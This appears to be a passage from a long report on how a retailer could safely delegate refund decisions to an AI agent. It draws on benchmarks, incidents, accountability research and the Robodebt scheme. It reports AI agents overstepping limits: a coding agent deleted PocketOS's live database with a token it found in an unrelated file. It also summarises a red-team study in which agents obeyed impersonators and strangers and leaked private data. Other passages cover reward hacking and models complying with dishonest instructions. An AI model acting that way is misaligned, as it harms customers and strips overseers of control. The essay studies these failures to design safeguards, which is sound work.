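The researchers also gave 54 professionals the agent's role, some with an AI assistant. On the tasks where both faced the same checks, the average agent scored 26 percentage points higher than the professionals on technical checks and 21 points higher on most organisational ones. On discretion and fairness it led by 1 point, which could easily be chance, although Astra 6.2 was ahead there as well. But the professionals were at a disadvantage because they were new to the company and their clock ran eight times faster than real time, whereas an agent's turn took 30 seconds however much it read. An experienced programming director would know about the sales manager without looking it up. The comparison therefore can't show whether an agent would do better than the employee it replaces.

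The corresponding author works at Mercor, which sells AI evaluation and so benefits if companies conclude that they need more of it. However, the researchers have released the code and all 100 tasks, so others can repeat the test.

### Setting authority by type of decision

Astra 6.2's failures cluster on particular tasks. It passed 50% of the tasks in all three runs, failed 16% every time, and was inconsistent on the remaining 34%. If it had the same 68.2% chance of passing on every task and every run, it would have passed all three runs on only 32% of tasks (0.682³) and at least one run on 97%, compared with the measured 50% and 84%.

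Because failures cluster on certain tasks, a company can withhold the decisions that the agent tends to get wrong and delegate the rest. If failures could occur anywhere, the company could only choose whether to trust the agent with the whole job. Clustering on tasks does not prove that failures depend on the type of decision, but the results by type suggest that they do. Astra 6.2 failed 14.2% of the checks that required it to hold back and 5.5% of those that required it to act.

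The retailer still has to find out where its own agent fails, and one successful trial isn't enough to show that. An agent that handles a kind of request correctly two times in three will pass three trials in a row 30% of the time, but ten in a row less than 2% of the time, so it makes sense to run each kind of request about ten times. The retailer should also repeat the trials whenever the model changes, including through the silent updates that Spinellis warned of, because limits that suit one model may not suit its replacement. In CoworkerBench, different models failed different tasks, and the correlation between two models' results was only 0.37 on average after correction for chance variation between runs.

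The retailer needs a list of everything the agent could decide, promise or disclose before it can set the limits. Managers tend to remember the decisions because those involve money, but they can easily overlook promises and disclosures, which are only sentences in a message. In CoworkerBench, agents failed 243 checks by committing to something, such as a date or a colleague's time, before the person whose decision it was had agreed. They failed 368 by stating a guess as fact.

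The retailer can then sort the list by whether it could reverse a mistake and what the mistake would cost. For ordinary refunds the calculation is simple. If *p* is the share of decisions that the agent gets wrong, *L* is the loss from a wrong one and *c* is the cost of having a person check it, checking pays when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a clerk who costs £15 an hour takes three minutes to check a refund, so that *c* is 75p. Checking £40 refunds pays only if the agent gets more than about 1.9% of them wrong. For £400 refunds the threshold is 0.19%. This assumes that the clerk catches every mistake. Both thresholds would be higher if the clerk missed some.

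The formula also treats mistakes as separate events, whereas an agent may repeat the same one all day. The retailer therefore needs a cap on the daily total as well as on each refund. The clerks grant about £2,000 of exceptions each working day. A daily cap of £3,000 would leave room for a busy day and stop an agent that had started waiving the 30-day limit for everybody.

Some mistakes do not fit the formula because nobody can put a sensible figure on *L*. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that the retailer suspects her of fraud, a refund will not undo the accusation. A person should decide whether to make such an accusation, however rarely the agent is wrong.

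An agent can also do harm by waiting. Suppose it notices the scorched kettles on a Friday evening. Pausing shipments until Monday would lose a few sales if the agent were mistaken, but waiting for a manager might lead to a fire. Only a person should have the right to withdraw a product, but the agent could have the right to pause shipments. CoworkerBench has 72 checks that require an agent to use authority it already has instead of waiting for permission. The retailer's list should likewise include the decisions the agent must make alone.

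Part of the result might look like this:

| What the agent might do | Cost of a mistake | Who decides | How the retailer enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a refund that the policy allows | The price of the item | The agent, up to £100 | The payment system rejects larger sums |
| Waive the 30-day limit | The price of the item, and unfairness to other customers | The agent, on written grounds such as bereavement | The payment system stops exceptions at £3,000 a day |
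| Promise a replacement by a certain date | A courier's fee or an angry customer | The agent, once the warehouse has confirmed | Software holds any message with an unconfirmed date |
| Pause shipments of a product | A few lost sales | The agent | The warehouse system lets it pause but not withdraw |
| Tell a customer that the retailer suspects fraud | Lasting harm to an innocent person | A clerk | The agent cannot open the fraud file |

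### Enforcing the limits in permissions

The last column matters because an agent can break a rule that it has only been told about. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post by the company's founder, Crane, describes what happened. The agent was doing a routine job in a test copy of the system when it ran into a problem with login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token (a string of characters that works like a key) in an unrelated file and used it to send one command to the cloud provider, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of who they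 were.

The agent's written rules banned guessing, and banned irreversible commands on the code's version history unless the user asked for them. The second rule did not strictly cover storage volumes, and nobody can write a rule for every destructive command. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. This is plausible, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the real limits have to be in the systems the agent uses.

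Railway, the provider, broadly agrees in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. PocketOS had created the token only to manage web addresses, but the token gave access to everything in the account. Crane complains that all of Railway's tokens had such powers. Abdelwahab replies that some were limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that Railway did not make it obvious which to choose. People using Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo a deletion, while the same command sent by software took effect immediately. Railway later recovered the data, as both companies confirmed to 6abc, and its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) extends the 48-hour period to deletions made by software. One of Railway's commands for deleting files does not run when an AI agent invokes it, according to the company's documentation, but this helps only if the software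 can detect that an agent is calling.

An outage at Amazon in December 2025 is harder to interpret because the company disputes the press reports. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to a customer-facing system. According to The Decoder's summary of their account, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon calls the interruption brief and blames user error, saying somebody had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions). It says the problem affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. It also argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change.

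Even by Amazon's account, the permissions were wrong. A person with the same role could have done the same damage, as the company says, but an engineer who would have to explain the outage to colleagues would probably have hesitated to delete the environment. Broad permissions that were tolerable for people may therefore be dangerous for an agent. Amazon has since required peer review for access to its live systems.

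A similar dispute followed several failures of Amazon's retail website in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but somebody removed the reference before the meeting about the failures. Amazon says that only one incident involved AI and that its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an agent that took inaccurate advice from an old internal wiki.

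In practice an agent can do anything its credentials allow, and that includes any credentials it can find. The retailer should give the refund agent its own login to the payment system, with the £100 limit set there. It should also remove other passwords and tokens from every file the agent can read, and keep the test system's credentials separate from the live ones. Crane recommends limiting each token by operation as well as by environment, so that a key for managing web addresses can't delete anything. He also wants destructive actions to require a confirmation that the agent can't supply itself, such as a code sent to somebody's phone.

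Permissions work well for payments and deletions. They also work for secrets, since an agent can't disclose a file it has never opened. They work much less well for promises, because an agent that can email customers can promise them anything. Software can hold back messages that mention a date or a sum with no matching record, but it will miss some, so the retailer still depends partly on instructions. It should let the agent write freely only where it could afford to honour a mistaken promise, for example by paying a courier to deliver a kettle on the day the agent promised.

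### Approving outcomes instead of steps

Where the list requires a person's approval, the retailer has to decide what that person will see. At its highest effort, Astra 6.2 averaged 53 turns per simulated day. Nobody could properly review every turn of several such agents, and it is often hard to tell from a single turn where the work is heading. The command that deleted PocketOS's database identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers. A person who saw only that command might well have approved it, but would probably have refused a request that read "delete the live bookings of every customer".

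A feature in Railway's dashboard collects a user's changes and shows how they would alter the system before any of them takes effect. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's own agent has to submit destructive operations for the same kind of review.

Suppose the retailer's agent finds that 3,000 customers bought a kettle from the faulty batch and proposes to refund them all. Each refund is £40, which is well below the agent's limit and would look reasonable on its own, but together they come to £120,000. The retailer therefore needs a rule that many small decisions made for the same reason count as one large decision. Under this rule, the agent should make one request that states the total, the number of customers and the evidence for the fault, and the payment system should then release no more than the sum the manager approved. The rule does not ensure that the manager reads the request before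 approving it.

### Whose instructions the agent follows

All these limits depend on the agent knowing who is entitled to change them. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead a group of agents. Each agent had an owner, an email account, a chat service and extensive control of its own computer.

The agents complied with most requests from people other than their owners, unless the requests looked obviously harmful. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails after he told it that time was running out. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number in an email, but disclosed it when asked for the whole email. A third agent noticed when a researcher changed his display name to that of its owner, because his account had not changed. When he tried again in a new private conversation, where the agent had no record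 of the earlier attempt, it accepted him as its owner.

Shapira and colleagues argue that the agents had no reliable model of whom they served and what they owed to everyone else. They tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully. This is partly because a language model receives its owner's orders and a stranger's email as the same kind of text. The agents were better at recognising harmful acts than at recognising when someone had no right to make a request. One refused to forge the sender of an email however the researcher reframed the request, and another refused to alter stored emails.

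The study shows that such failures can happen but not how often, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and did not count successes. It also used models from early 2026 and gave them far more freedom than a sensible company would. But in CoworkerBench, which mostly used newer models, agents still failed 271 checks because they gave in to pressure from someone without the authority to decide.

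At the refund desk, some customers will say, truthfully or not, that a manager has already approved their refund. The agent should then look for the approval in the payment system, and the system should refuse to pay if there is none. Clerks and managers should instruct the agent only through accounts that require a login, since anybody can type a manager's name. The agent should also be unable to edit its own rules. The agents in Shapira and colleagues' study could rewrite theirs, and the researcher who posed as an owner persuaded one to delete its files and give him administrative access.

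## Replacing judgement shaped by consequences

The retailer has left accusations of fraud to its clerks, who could face a complaint if they are wrong. But its AI agent will still refuse refunds and grant exceptions, and the retailer wants it to take the same care over these decisions. The retailer needs to know how much the fear of complaints improved the clerks' decisions before it looks for a substitute.

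### How expected consequences change human judgement

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four controversial policies, including the death penalty and affirmative action quotas. Some participants believed their answers were anonymous, while the rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Of those who expected a conversation, some knew the other person was liberal, some knew the person was conservative, and some knew nothing about the person's views. The researchers also varied whether people wrote down their thoughts before or after committing to a position, and scored the thoughts for complexity. Somebody who wrote only that a civilised society does not kill its citizens would score 1, while somebody who weighed the horror of some crimes against the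 danger of executing an innocent person would score 3.

The results supported the researchers' three predictions. People who knew the listener's politics shifted their opinions towards the listener's, which saved them the effort of thinking. People who did not know them, and had not yet taken a position, thought in more complex ways and tried to anticipate objections. Those who had already taken a position spent most of their effort defending it.

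Ten years later, *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the wider research and reached a similar conclusion. Accountability makes people more self-critical mainly when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, value accuracy, and care more about how people reached the decision than how it turned out. Without these conditions, people tend to conform or justify themselves. The conditions are hard to meet, and Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

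Fear of an inquiry makes the refund clerk more careful mainly when she has not yet decided and expects someone whose preference she doesn't know to examine her reasoning. Her situation may meet few of these conditions. If she knows her manager is hard on fraud, she may be quicker to accuse customers of it. If she has already refused someone over the phone, the prospect of an inquiry gives her a reason to look for evidence that she was right.

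Workers can manipulate the results they are judged by, though results are tempting to use because they are easier to see. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) gives the example of division managers at H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. They produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and prepaying for services, which harmed the company as a whole.

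Employees who are judged on their process usually know which procedure is approved, so they can satisfy an evaluator by following it even when it is defective. Laboratory experiments tend to hide this weakness. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) points out that participants in most of these experiments do not know which procedures their evaluators approve of, so they think broadly to be safe. The paper also cites an experiment in which people did better when judged by outcomes, on a task that called for an overall impression instead of step-by-step analysis.

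Results from more realistic studies are mixed. The Accountable Governance project at Utrecht University gave professional regulators a case with conflicting and incomplete information. Regulators who expected to answer for their judgement recalled the information more accurately and did not give undue weight to whatever they had read last. *Do the Right Thing* reports that, in a simulated meeting, accountability could lead advertising agency staff to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to over what was most accurate. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, having to justify a judgement only made people less confident in it. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a review of 266 experiments, finds many desirable effects but notes that they do not always carry over to public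 administration.

So the retailer should try to reproduce only the practice of looking for objections before deciding. It should not assume that every clerk was careful because she had something to lose, and it has no reason to copy the conformity and self-justification that fear of loss can also produce.

### Career concerns

Consequences can also reach people slowly, through their careers. Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, considers an employee whose contract does not tie her pay to results. Her employer pays her what it expects her work to be worth, based on her past performance. Good work this year therefore raises her pay in later years, so she has a reason to make an effort even though nobody can observe it directly.

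Holmström shows that workers' concern for their reputations can help or harm the firm, depending on how well what builds a reputation matches what makes the firm money. For example, a clerk who hopes to join the fraud team might try to impress her manager by catching fraudsters, which would give her a reason to accuse people on weak evidence.

A refund agent also builds up a record, but any benefit from a good one goes to the company that sells the agent. That vendor has career concerns because it wants the retailer to renew the contract and other retailers to hear good reports, so it has an incentive to make the agent perform well on whatever the retailer measures. If the retailer measures only how quickly the agent closes requests, the vendor has little reason to worry about the widower who gave up.

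### Rewards and values in training

The most direct way to change an agent's behaviour is to train it. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. This can make an agent lastingly careful. But the scoring happens before the agent starts work, so training influences it more as upbringing influences a person than as a salary does. By the time the agent answers a customer, it usually has nothing left to gain or lose.

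The model may learn to score well instead of helping, much as the Heinz managers learned to earn bonuses. Suppose the developer penalises every false accusation of fraud. An agent could avoid the penalty by checking the evidence more thoroughly or by never alleging fraud. If 1% of the retailer's 20,000 monthly requests were fraudulent, an agent that never alleged fraud would make no false accusations but would pay £8,000 a month to fraudsters. The developer could also penalise missed fraud, but only if it can find out which requests were fraudulent. If it can't, it may reward the agent for whatever looks convincing to the person or program doing the scoring.

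Another approach is to train a model on values together with the reasons for them. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its general-access Claude models. The previous version listed separate principles, while the new one explains why Claude should behave in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. One of its professional standards is to do careful work even if nobody will check it. A clerk who is careful only for fear of a complaint might stop being careful if her decisions became anonymous, but a model that had fully absorbed this standard would not.

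The constitution also gives a reason to think that values could work better than fear. If developers train a model to recommend professional help whenever someone raises an emotional subject, even when this does not serve the person, the model might learn the broader lesson that protecting itself matters more than helping. An organisation that frightens its staff can teach them the same thing. A clerk who refuses every difficult request that policy allows her to refuse is safe from criticism, but she does little to help a bereaved customer.

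The retailer has no way to confirm that the training has worked. Anthropic acknowledges that its current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values, so it generally asks Claude to put human oversight ahead of its own ethical judgement when the two conflict. An agent with good values may also not know who is entitled to decide, and the models' mistakes in CoworkerBench were often of this kind.

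If training fails, the agent's rewards and values don't compensate the customer, who bears the loss unless the retailer covers it. The retailer usually can't retrain the vendor's model, but it can ask the vendor what the training rewarded and test whether the agent is equally careful when nothing in the prompt suggests that anyone will check its work.

### Threats and payments in prompts

It is easy to tell an agent that it will earn a bonus for good work or be shut down for a mistake. In *Prompting Science Report 3*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested such prompts on five language models, using 198 very difficult science questions and 100 engineering questions. All were multiple choice, and each question was repeated 25 times under each prompt. In some prompts, the researchers offered the model a tip of a thousand or a trillion dollars. In others, they threatened to punch it or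 report it to the human resources department.

In general, neither the tips nor the threats significantly changed a model's overall score. On individual questions they sometimes raised or lowered accuracy by more than 30 percentage points, but there was no good way to predict which would happen. A user who tried a threat on one question and got a better answer could easily have concluded that threats work.

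The result is not surprising if a prompt changes only the text that the model receives, since the model never gets the trillion dollars and could not keep it. A threat could still have an effect, because models learn from human writing in which people may well work harder when the stakes are high, but any such effect was small or unpredictable on these tests. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and exam questions measure whether a model can find the right answer, not whether it will respect a limit. A retailer that wants to try threats should therefore test them on its own cases. It would probably do better to give the model a clear instruction, such as to look for a second order before calling an invoice a duplicate.

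These promises also compensate nobody, since no money exists behind them.

### A track record that changes the agent's authority

The retailer can make an agent's authority depend on how well it has done so far. The retailer might start by letting the agent pay refunds of up to £40, have clerks check the results, and raise the limit if they find no mistakes. This arrangement works with a person partly because she wants the extra authority, but it can work with an agent even if the agent doesn't, because the retailer gives fewer decisions to a system that makes mistakes.

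How long the record needs to be depends on the cost of a mistake. An agent that gets a share *p* of its decisions wrong will get *n* decisions right in a row with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Once this falls below 5%, the retailer can be reasonably confident that the true error rate is below *p*. To show that the agent's error rate is below the 1.9% threshold for checking £40 refunds, the retailer needs about 160 correct decisions in a row. The 0.19% threshold for £400 refunds requires about 1,600, so the clerks will have to check many decisions before the retailer can sensibly raise the limit to £400.

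The calculation assumes that future requests resemble past ones. A record of 1,600 correct refunds is no evidence of how the agent will handle bereaved customers if none of those refunds involved one. The record also stops applying when the model is updated, so the limit should drop again until the agent has passed fresh checks. The record would mislead the retailer if the agent behaved better when it could tell that somebody was checking, so some checks should be undetectable to the agent.

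Narrowing authority is in one respect harder for agents than for people. If one of 25 clerks proves careless, the manager can take away that clerk's right to grant exceptions and leave the work to the other 24. But copies of an agent usually run on the same model with the same instructions, so a fault in one is likely to be present in the others. The manager must then restrict all of them, which could close the desk for the afternoon, and she may be tempted to overlook the problem instead. The retailer can reduce this temptation by keeping enough trained clerks to handle the urgent cases.

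A track record limits future losses but doesn't compensate anyone for past ones. While the agent is earning its authority, the retailer pays for the checks, and customers bear the losses from wrong refusals that nobody notices.

### Agents that give and use accounts

An agent could also explain its conduct and change it in response to criticism. Cranefield and Oren describe agents that decide in advance what information to keep in case somebody later asks for an account. The agent would then supply that information, answer questions about it, and accept a judgement. A useful judgement could be a new plan for the agent to follow. The agent might also ask other agents to account for themselves.

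An agent at the refund desk might record its reason for refusing a late return before it sends the refusal. A clerk reviewing the case asks why the agent gave no weight to the customer's bereavement, finds that it had read "late" in "my late wife" as describing the return, and corrects its instructions. Every copy of the agent can use the correction the same day, whereas telling twenty-five clerks would require a meeting, and some of them would not attend.

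This is a real advantage over human accountability, but the agent improves because somebody examined its reasons and changed its instructions, not because it fears punishment. Cranefield and Oren suggest that rational agents could also avoid the way people become overcautious and pay attention to irrelevant matters when they expect to answer for a decision. They allow that agents could inherit this problem from human biases in their design. Their paper sets out a research programme, so evidence that such agents behave better is still to come.

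In the experiment on political opinions, people who knew what their audience thought moved towards it. Language models may do something similar if the prompt reveals what the manager hopes to hear. The retailer could test this now by giving the agent the same 100 late returns three times, once with a note that the manager worries about fraud, once with a note that she worries about complaints, and once with no note. If the agent's decisions change with the note, its explanations probably reflect the manager's views as well as the evidence. The retailer should then replace her views in the prompt with her actual rules.

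### Deposits, insurance and legal personhood

Money can be put at risk on an agent's behalf. Suppose the vendor of a retailer's AI agent deposits £20,000 with a third party, and the agent then misreads the refund policy and wrongly refuses 400 customers an average of £40 each. The customers receive £16,000 from the deposit. The vendor bears the loss, which gives it a strong reason to have its engineers correct the fault, but the agent works as before until they do. If the retailer had provided the deposit, the customers would still have been compensated, but the vendor would have had less reason to correct the fault quickly.

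Insurance moves the loss to an insurer, which spreads it among its customers through premiums. This can make the retailer less careful, because somebody else will pay for mistakes. Insurers usually respond by making the policyholder pay the first part of a loss, called the excess, and by charging more after a claim. With an excess of £5,000, the retailer would pay the first £5,000 of the £16,000 loss and the insurer would pay the other £11,000, so the retailer would still have some reason to check the agent's work.

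Legal personhood would go further by making the agent itself the defendant. Leibo and colleagues argue that personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that can be separated, so a society could make an AI agent subject to sanctions without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious. They compare this with maritime law, where a court can arrest a ship that has caused great harm and sell it to pay the claim, because the owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Similarly, a court might seize an agent's operating funds or stop its software from running.

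The proposal's strongest example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms somebody, there may be no person to sue. The proposal makes sense there, since some compensation is better than none. The threat of seizure might also make the agent more careful, depending on how the agent works. An agent that plans ahead and needs money to reach its goals has a reason to avoid losing it, which could lead it to take more care or to hide the money, as people do.

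The refund agent has an owner with a shop and a bank account, so personhood would add little and might make matters worse. If the law allowed customers to claim only against the agent, and the agent held £6,000, the 400 customers would be £10,000 short. The retailer would have escaped a loss that it was in the best position to prevent. This is a reason to keep the retailer liable for what the agent does, whatever legal status the agent has. (How a court should set the compensation is a separate matter.)

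### Does an agent need something to lose?

People who work with AI disagree about how much of this matters. Some argue that an agent with nothing to lose lacks a necessary check, because training and instructions can fail unnoticed. A person's fear of dismissal may still restrain her when her conscience doesn't. Spinellis's doubt that an agent will hesitate or object fits this view.

The other side replies that incentives only get workers to use the ability they have. A clerk may read the whole file to earn a bonus, but the bonus won't help her recognise a forged receipt. If agents mostly fail because they can't do the work, giving them something to lose would achieve nothing. If they can do it, good values should be enough to make them try. A company can also replace a model that performs badly, so the model does face some consequences.

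The best evidence on how AI agents and people respond to a bad instruction comes from *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), a series of 13 experiments published in *Nature*. In one, people wrote instructions for somebody else to report die rolls, where higher reports earned more money. The researchers gave these instructions to 975 human agents and to language models. When the instructions asked for complete dishonesty, the human agents complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In a similar game about evading tax, the figures were 26% and 61%.

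The human agents stood to earn a bonus for following their instructions, so those who refused were acting against their financial interest. Köbis and his co-authors think they held back because people dislike being dishonest. If so, the restraint that the people had and the models lacked was a conscience, and the experiment supports the first side less than it appears to. It shows the value of a conscience more than the value of consequences, and it leaves open whether training could give a model a reliable substitute for one.

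The researchers also tried adding warnings to the instructions. An explicit ban on misreporting the die rolls reduced cheating more than a general reminder about fairness and integrity, but usually did not eliminate it. The ban worked best at the end of the user's own instructions. GPT-4 responded to the warnings much better than three newer models did, and Köbis and colleagues suggest that developers may have optimised the newer models more strongly for pleasing users. That explanation is speculative, but training that rewards the wrong thing can be expected to produce this kind of result. All four models are now well behind current ones, so the percentages are weak evidence of what a model would do today.

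A smaller study bears on whether inner restraint can replace outside checks. Schori-Eyal, Sobol-Sarag and colleagues (2022), in *Shamed If You Do, Shamed If You Do Not*, asked 73 Jewish-Israeli students to decide whether to shoot a possible attacker in each of eight short scenarios. Some expected to be interviewed about their reasons, while the others believed their decisions were anonymous. Expecting an interview made students more cautious if they had earlier predicted that they would feel little shame about killing a civilian by mistake, but not if they had predicted a lot.

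The sample was small, and the more ashamed students may have already been so cautious that there was little room for an effect. Still, the result fits the view that people with strong inner restraint need outside checks less. An employer can rarely tell in advance who those people are, so it applies the checks to everyone. The retailer is in the same position with its agent, but can run thousands of tests before relying on the agent.

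The disagreement therefore depends largely on how well the retailer can verify the agent's behaviour in the cases that matter. It can do this quite well for ordinary refunds, and the second side is probably right that a well-trained agent doesn't need to have anything to lose there. For rare and serious decisions, testing will always be limited, so the retailer needs somebody who will be worse off if the decision is bad and can therefore be expected to worry about what the tests missed. At present, that has to be a person or a company.

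### How delegation weakens the delegator's restraint

Giving that role to a person assumes that she will still feel restrained when the agent does the work. Köbis and his co-authors give a reason to doubt this. In their first experiment, 597 people could earn between one and six cents for each of ten die rolls, depending on the number reported. Honest reporting would earn 35 cents on average, and reporting a six every time would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had to leave the reporting to a machine, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it.

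| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Stated which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

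A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, produced very similar figures among those who did. Honesty fell furthest when people could get the benefit of cheating without spelling it out. People who write "if the die shows a one, report a six" can hardly avoid knowing that they are cheating, but turning a dial towards profit lets them tell themselves that the machine chose how to earn it. This can't be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell by about 20 percentage points when people had to write explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected.

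The stakes were a few cents and the cheating had no obvious victim, so managers with real customers may cheat less. When 390 people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people to. The type of instruction seems to matter at least as much as whether a person or a machine receives it.

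For the retailer, the risk comes from instructions such as "keep refund costs down". A finance director could give an agent that goal without deciding to turn away bereaved customers, and the agent might turn them away anyway. A clerk given the same instruction could have asked whether she meant that. The retailer should require managers to write rules rather than goals wherever they can, including the grounds on which the agent must refuse a request. Where a goal is unavoidable, the retailer should test the agent on last month's requests before the goal takes effect, and have the director read twenty of the refusals alongside the customers' messages.

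## Keeping errors correctable where they appear

Even a careful agent will get some refunds wrong, so the retailer needs someone or something at the desk that can correct mistakes. Clerks did this routinely. For example, a customer might return a lamp 20 days after receiving it. The courier took 18 days to deliver it, and the retailer's system counts from the day it left the warehouse, so the screen shows 38 days when the policy allows 30. A good clerk would still refund her.

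### The steps of a local correction

A retailer's clerk has to notice an error before correcting it, perhaps because a customer sounds surprised to hear that she is late and the clerk knows that her courier is slow. An agent may read the same complaint, but the retailer's own record looks normal, so the agent needs something to compare it with, such as the courier's tracking data. Johnson's *How does your organization know it's wrong* retells the sociologist Shoshana Zuboff's account of pulp mills in the 1980s. When the mills moved their operators into control rooms, some operators sneaked back to touch the equipment because they did not trust the screens. One had judged pulp by chewing it, which gave information that no sensor recorded.

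Next she stops and leaves the request open while she checks. She can do this if nobody makes her close every request before the call ends. An AI agent needs an "undecided" option and a person to handle the undecided cases. If the software accepts only "pay" or "refuse", the agent has to choose one.

The clerk repairs the error by entering the correct delivery date and approving the refund. To do the same, an agent needs the same access to the record, plus a log that lets somebody undo its changes. If the system rejects the new date, the clerk can waive the 30-day limit. An agent can do that only if the retailer has explicitly given it the authority.

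Finally, she tells whoever maintains the system that it is counting from the wrong day. She knows who that is, and that person will probably listen to a colleague. An agent can easily send the same message, but someone's job must include answering it. Otherwise the refund helps only this customer, and the next one with a slow parcel is refused too.

### How Robodebt removed these steps

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an organisation removes most of these steps at once. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to reclaim social security payments from people who had supposedly earned more than they declared. Robodebt was rule-based software that repeated a fixed calculation, not an AI agent.

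Under Australian law, these benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains that the software took the income employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and spread it evenly over the fortnights. If the person did not provide better information, the department treated this average as their real income and demanded repayment of the difference.

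Deanna Amato's case shows how this produced a false debt. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), she earned A$24,811 at a café in the year to June 2012, an average of about $950 a fortnight. She began studying full-time in February and received $2,882 in student benefits for the months to the end of June. She later told the Royal Commission that she had worked full-time only in the first half of that year. Averaging treated some of those wages as if she had earned them while studying, so the department claimed $2,754, including a penalty fee. After she went to court, the department recalculated, and Victoria Legal Aid (2019), which represented her, reported that the true overpayment was $1.48.

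Averaging income is harmless for somebody with a steady wage, but few people on benefits have one. An analysis for the Royal Commission, described on the tax policy website Austaxpolicy, found that only between under 3% and 10% of recipients with earnings had a stable income over a year, depending on the benefit.

Before Robodebt, a mismatch with the tax data was only a reason to investigate. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not resolve the mismatch, required the employer to give details. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from its first three financial years, mostly without an officer's involvement. Recipients got a letter telling them to explain the mismatch online. Some had to account for work they had done five years earlier, although the department's website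 had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging.

The department later put officers back into the process, but this did not help Amato. Its letters went to an address she had left in 2014. An officer phoned twice, left messages, and within an hour of the second call decided to use the averaged figures. The officer could see the fortnightly income that Amato had reported in 2012, which was in the department's own system, but had no authority to use it unless Amato verified it in conversation.

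Staff noticed the problem, and some told their superiors. The Attorney-General's Department's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023), a summary of the inquiry's findings, describes a 2015 pilot in which about 60% of recipients did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. Officials drafted a brief on the results for the department's secretary, its most senior official, but a manager decided not to send it. In early 2016 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, raised her concerns with her supervisor and a help desk, then with her directors. A year later she emailed the secretary, who in the Commission's view failed to engage with her concerns. The Canberra Times reports that Taylor retired in mid-2017, after her warnings that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people went unheeded. The New Daily (2024) reports that the Public Service Commissioner eventually found the secretary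 had committed 12 breaches, including responding insufficiently to public criticism and whistleblowers.

Appeals did not stop the scheme either. Several members of the appeals tribunal ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department complied with each ruling but kept averaging for everyone else, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish these rulings. The minister likewise did not order a comprehensive review, although he knew by July 2017 that the families of at least two people who had died by suicide considered the scheme a factor.

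The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that averages could not support a debt without further evidence. It refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. The budget package that introduced the scheme was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, after several class actions.

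### Which lessons apply to AI agents

The Robodebt software could not notice that Amato's averaged income conflicted with the income she reported at the time. An AI agent might have noticed, because it could have read the record of her studies and compared the two. But noticing would have achieved little if the agent's instructions made the tax data decisive, as the officer's instructions effectively did. An O'Reilly article agrees with Spinellis that agents seldom object and calls them "directable to a fault", though it has no data on this point and its author's company sells tools for controlling agents.

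The more transferable lessons concern how the department organised the work around the software. It treated silence as evidence and corrected individual cases without changing the rule. A company could make both mistakes even with the most capable agent available.

Better engineering could have fixed only part of the problem. The social services department's own lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not fit the legislation, and the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. Better software cannot help if managers would rather not know about a problem, so the measures below are useful only to an organisation that intends to act on what it learns.

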